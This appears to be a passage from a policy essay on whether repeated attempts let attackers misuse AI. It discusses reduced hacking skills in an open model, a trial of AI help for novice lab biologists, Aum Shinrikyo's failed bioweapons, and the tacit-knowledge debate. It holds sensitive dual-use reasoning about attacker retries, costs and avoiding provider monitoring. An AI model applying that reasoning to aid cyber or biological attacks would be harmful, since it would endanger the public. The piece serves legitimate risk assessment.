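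The target can still detect attacks on its own network, and someone still has to pay for the computing. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary home computer, so many users would have to rent machines. The rental company could check its customers' identities, though it might not see what they do. But an attacker who searches a private copy of a program for flaws doesn't alert the target, and one who also runs an open model on their own machines doesn't alert a provider either.

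A developer can still try to lower p before it publishes the weights. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It removed security-related material from two stages of training, then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

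Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the 90.5% and 81% are the shares of tasks solved within three attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores would imply the following:

| | Trained without the cuts | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within three attempts | 90.5% | 81.0% |
| Implied success rate per attempt | 54% | 43% |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of success | 4 | 6 |

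On these assumptions, an attacker would need about two extra attempts to make up for the cuts. At the other extreme, the released version might fail on the tasks it lost no matter how many times an attacker retried. That would protect a target whose only flaw was of that kind, but an attacker with a choice of flaws could still use four out of five. The published scores don't show which case is correct.

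The difference between the two versions may also be partly luck. Constantin gives a score of 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and all four scores fit a test of 21 tasks (19, 17, 7 and 18 solved). If the test was that small, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts, which could easily happen by chance alone.

Moonshot aimed to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, and it says the released version remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, though it doesn't argue that this version is harmless. DeepSeek's higher score supports the point about freely available models, since attackers already had an open model that was at least as good. But the closed models come with monitoring and bans, so an open model with an equal or slightly lower success rate can still be more dangerous, because nobody can see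 the attempts. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as those checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes this argument seriously, but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models because it rests on Moonshot's own test.

A small cut matters more where failures have serious consequences. With only one attempt, the implied chance of success falls from 54% to 43%. The cut matters even more in a chain of steps that has to start again after every failure. A chain of five such steps would succeed 4.8% of the time without the cuts and 1.4% with them.

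To protect against someone who can retry freely, a developer would have to cut the success rate many times over. Needing six attempts instead of four would raise an attacker's bill from about $15 to $23, at the $3.81 a run that Irregular paid for its encryption task. Cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success from 299 to about 30,000, and the cost from about $1,100 to $114,000.

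## How far does trial and error carry people working in a laboratory?

Beginners can learn some laboratory skills by trial and error within weeks. Repetition helps them much less when each attempt takes days, or when a mistake they haven't noticed spoils every attempt. In the largest trial so far, about 6% of novices completed three core tasks in eight weeks, although they could try each task as often as they liked. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that eventually killed people with a chemical weapon, spent years trying to make biological weapons and caused no known casualties with them.

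### 153 novices and unlimited attempts

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran a trial with 153 volunteers in Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Most volunteers were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

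Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Participants had to keep human cells growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a harmless virus. They also had a warm-up task, measuring small amounts of liquid with a pipette, and a final task, measuring an amount of RNA. Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out for themselves why an attempt had failed.

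Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task, and Hong and colleagues report how many attempts the successful participants needed:

| Task | Succeeded, internet only | Succeeded, with AI | Median attempts, internet only | Median attempts, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
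| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The AI group did no better on the main measure. Four of its 77 members (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people (6.6%) who had only the internet.

AI seemed to help most with cell culture. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as finishing on the last day. The difference in success rates could still be due to chance. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants, but passed it among the 128 who attended regularly. Comparing five tasks also made it more likely that at least one would show a difference like this by chance.

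The trial was too small to show whether AI helps with the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With only nine successes, one or two lucky people could change the outcome. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The 95% confidence interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

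Combining all five tasks gives a more useful estimate, although the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a larger share of people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These models therefore probably gave novices a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely.

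For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The forecasters were 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Most expected higher completion rates than the groups achieved.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
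|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner, though 17 people is a small sample.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the result. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

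### Why unlimited attempts were not enough

Only 17% of participants ever succeeded at cloning, yet those who did needed a median of two attempts. If everyone had the same chance on every attempt and could continue indefinitely, a median of two would mean a success rate of at least 29% per attempt, and at least 97% of people would succeed within ten attempts.

Perhaps they ran out of time. If each person had time for only three attempts, a 6% chance of success per attempt would produce both results, with 17% of people succeeding and a median of two attempts among those who did. At that pace, someone who continued for a year could make about 25 attempts and would have a 79% chance of success.

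Or perhaps many people kept repeating something that couldn't work, so an extra year might have helped them little. The attempt counts don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only the people who succeeded. Other evidence suggests that both are partly right.

Participants had little time for virus production because they first had to succeed at cell culture. It took until day 45 for half of the internet group to do so, which left about eight days. The AI group reached the same point on day 31, with about 22 days left. AI may therefore have helped with virus production partly by leaving more time for it, although Hong and colleagues caution that their design can't separate such effects.

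Cloning provides the best evidence of repeated mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before cloning anything at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them. A person or an AI model can make both choices on a computer.

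In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 were doing something that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

So about half of these participants could not have succeeded, however carefully they worked, until they changed their plan. Of those with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If all 60 had started with such a plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at lab work.

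The AI models often caused the problem by giving wrong advice. The reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show that people without AI chose better. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

Participants who succeeded at one task were also more likely to succeed at the other. Of the 153 participants, 26 succeeded at cloning and 23 at producing the virus. If the two had been unrelated, about four people would have managed both, but nine did. Extra attempts help less when people differ this much, for the same reason that they help an AI model less when some tasks are much harder than others.

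### When a failure does not show its cause

The trial gave participants unusually good feedback on cloning. They could send off several samples a day for DNA sequencing and get the results within 24 hours. Sequencing accurately showed when a product was wrong, but participants still had to work out whether the fault lay in the choice of DNA, the method or the handling.

Suppose the gardener's shrub roots only with the right season, compost, watering, light and temperature. Each has two options, which makes 32 combinations. If a cutting takes two weeks to root or die, and the gardener tries one combination at a time in random order, finding the right one takes an average of 16.5 attempts, or 33 weeks. If the gardener could tell from a dead cutting exactly which choices were wrong, it would take at most two attempts, or four weeks.

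Unreliable results make the search longer still. If the right combination roots only half of the cuttings, one dead cutting is weak evidence that a combination is wrong. To have a 97% chance of seeing the right combination work at least once, the gardener would need to try five cuttings of each combination, which takes 160 cuttings instead of 32.

A laboratory novice can be worse off than this gardener, who knows which five things to vary. A novice who doesn't realise that the choice of DNA might be wrong will keep using the same DNA while varying everything else.

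### What newer models might change

Better AI models can stop giving wrong advice about DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several serious errors that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled badly worded questions much worse. They think a trial with newer models could find a larger benefit.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters who knew the 2025 results what share of an AI group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial. The median forecasts were 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030.

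These forecasts may be too low. If good advice raised the number of people who succeeded at cloning from 12 to 25 and, as in the original trial, a third of them also completed the other core tasks, about 11% of the AI group would complete all three. Better advice on one decision could therefore produce the success rate that forecasters expected for 2030, although this assumes the extra people would be as capable as the original 12.

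The gain would still come mainly from work that people can do on a computer, where AI already helps novices much more than it does in the laboratory. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites a study of eight sets of digital biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In the 2025 trial, even participants with a workable plan failed at cloning more often than they succeeded, which suggests that perfect advice would not have been enough for most participants.

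### Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo had far more time and money than the volunteers in Massachusetts. It grew out of a yoga studio in Tokyo in the 1980s, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, tells the story largely from interviews that Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and colleagues held with senior members, some of them on death row. (Bleek worked on the early stages of that research.)

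The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered his followers to acquire botulinum toxin after the cult lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary elections. They tested their product on mice, which showed no ill effects. A member who reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned didn't become ill either. The cult released it at several sites anyway. Nobody appears to have been harmed, and the authorities didn't notice.

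The test on mice was accurate, but the cult went ahead even though it knew the attempt had failed. An easy and accurate test reduces the number of attempts needed only if people act on the result.

That autumn, police arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police didn't know that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities there. But the cult thought the arrests meant a raid was coming, and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

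The cult revived its biological programme in 1992 and switched to anthrax. When it released the anthrax in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and some animals apparently died, but there were no known human casualties. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. After the anthrax failed, the cult went back to botulinum toxin and failed again, in attacks on individuals and at a subway station.

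The formula for retries under detection includes the chance that a failure ends the effort, and for the cult that chance was close to zero. The failures went unnoticed, except when people noticed a smell but didn't recognise it as a sign of a failed attack. Arrests for an unrelated crime interrupted the programme more than any failed attack did. Bleek argues that the absence of consequences emboldened the cult, and that failed attacks can be a warning of more successful ones. If someone had tested the 1993 samples promptly, the police might have had a reason to intervene almost two years before the subway attack.

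More attempts would probably not have made the biological programme succeed. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous form of either organism, so every attempt failed for the same reason. Even if the cult had solved that problem, it would have faced others, because it was also poor at the later steps. Secrecy contributed to the failure too, because the cult avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently for fear that investigators could trace its purchases.

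### Trying again and changing weapon

The cult's repeated attempts to use biological weapons caused no known casualties, but sarin, a chemical nerve agent, killed and injured people on several occasions. An evaluator who had put the cult's chance of making a working biological weapon near zero might have been right but would still have missed the danger from its chemical weapons.

The cult switched gradually from biological to chemical weapons. It worked on both from early on, and chemical weapons became a substitute as the biological attacks kept failing. Asahara eventually decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. The biological failures may therefore have helped the chemical programme by giving the cult a reason to concentrate on it.

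Persistence mattered within the chemical programme too. The cult made small amounts of several chemical agents besides sarin and tried to assassinate people with some of them, but mostly failed. The attacks that caused many casualties used sarin, which the cult made in larger amounts. The cult kept trying after failures, which gave it time to find a route that worked, but it gained nothing from retries on the biological route.

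Generalising from one very strange group would be risky. Bleek attributes the group's biological failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent. A more careful group might pay attention to its own tests, abandon a hopeless method sooner and save its attempts for a better one.

### How hard is tacit knowledge to acquire?

Aum's failures are among the main evidence in a dispute about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people who worry about AI overrate written instructions. Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon that a factory in Kazakhstan took five years to produce, despite receiving samples and detailed instructions from the institute that designed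 it. Adapting the process to the new site took about three of those years. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them.

In her view, secret programmes find it especially hard to learn. They usually start with little relevant expertise, and organising to avoid detection hinders learning. Even the threat of an inspection can make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its documents, much as Aum dismantled its facilities after the arrests in 1990. Each interruption means fewer attempts and the loss of some of the skill built up in earlier ones.

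Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this barrier is overstated. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that words can convey the main elements of success in such a project. They also asked three AI models from 2024 for guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

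Neither piece of evidence shows that a novice could make a biological weapon. The bomb-maker worked with chemicals, and Bleek finds that tacit knowledge matters more with living organisms. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection holds even if an AI model gives accurate guidance, because she doubts that novices could carry it out or tell good guidance from bad. The 2025 trial tested both abilities, and its results support her on the second, since many participants followed a wrong plan to the end.

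The trial's results on manual skill are less favourable to her. More than half of the people without AI learned cell culture within eight weeks, although experts often describe it as a skill learned from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be harder. Far more people failed at cloning, where an important part of the task was a decision made on paper.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, suggest dividing tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years of experience. They argue that treating all of this as one barrier makes it look higher than it is.

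Jia and colleagues also claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial can't confirm this, because its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, worked on simplified tasks, and never had to join the tasks together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that a dangerous organism is not yet a weapon, and that each later stage requires different skills and can ruin the work of the earlier ones.

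A team would avoid some of the difficulty because no member would need every skill. In a random group of ten participants from the trial, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one had succeeded at cloning and at least one at virus production, compared with about 6% for one person working alone. But the members would have to combine their work, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards as one of the hardest parts of a weapons programme, and Aum failed at biological weapons despite having a team.

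The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. The trial suggests that many people can get past the tacit barrier in basic laboratory work with weeks or months of practice. The Soviet example supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view when the goal is a working weapon, because even experts with samples and instructions needed years. However, her historical cases predate modern AI, so they can't show how much of that time was spent on problems that a good adviser could have diagnosed.

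### Would better diagnosis mean fewer attempts?

In ordinary troubleshooting, a good adviser might save a modest number of attempts. Suppose a failure has five equally likely causes, and testing a remedy for each takes one attempt. Working through them in random order takes three attempts on average. If an adviser's first suggestion is right 60% of the time, the average falls to two. If each attempt takes two weeks, a project with ten such problems would take an average of 40 weeks with the adviser, compared with 60 without.

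Good diagnosis helps much more when a person would never have found the cause alone. Better advice about DNA could have raised the success rate of 31 people in the trial from zero to perhaps 41%. Retrying the same plan could not have done this, no matter how many times they tried. But someone who trusts an adviser that keeps giving the same wrong diagnosis may never try the remedy that works.

AI models already do well on written tests of troubleshooting. According to METR, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. But those questions describe the problem in an expert's words. A novice has to work out what to describe, and may not know which detail is unusual.

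Uploading pictures could help with this, but 40% of the AI group never did. They may not have lost much, since neither the number of images people uploaded nor how heavily they used AI predicted who would succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells or careful handling look like.

Newer models can also learn from experimental results. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), AI models chose which genes to test over several rounds to find those with a particular effect. All the models did worse when the researchers hid which earlier choices had succeeded, so the models were using that information. An earlier study had found that several AI systems mostly ignored such feedback. A system trained specially for this work still used the results better than general-purpose models did.

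Choosing the next gene to test is easier to automate than finding out why a cell culture died. Each test result was clearly labelled, and nobody had to wonder whether a careless movement had spoiled it. Even so, good advice on what to try next would reduce the number of attempts in any search where each attempt is slow.

AI models might also weaken the argument about secrecy. A secret group can't easily ask an outside expert why its experiments keep failing, but it could ask an AI model, with less risk of exposure if it runs the model on its own computers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that the model can pass on only what words can express. That objection is strong for skills that people learn by working side by side, but weak for mistakes like choosing the wrong DNA.

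Automation could let people run experiments without doing the laboratory work by hand. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and direct the equipment that runs it, so users need less practical skill. But people set up the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, without living cells. For now, such a laboratory depends on skilled staff, who would be well placed to notice a user who kept failing at something suspicious.
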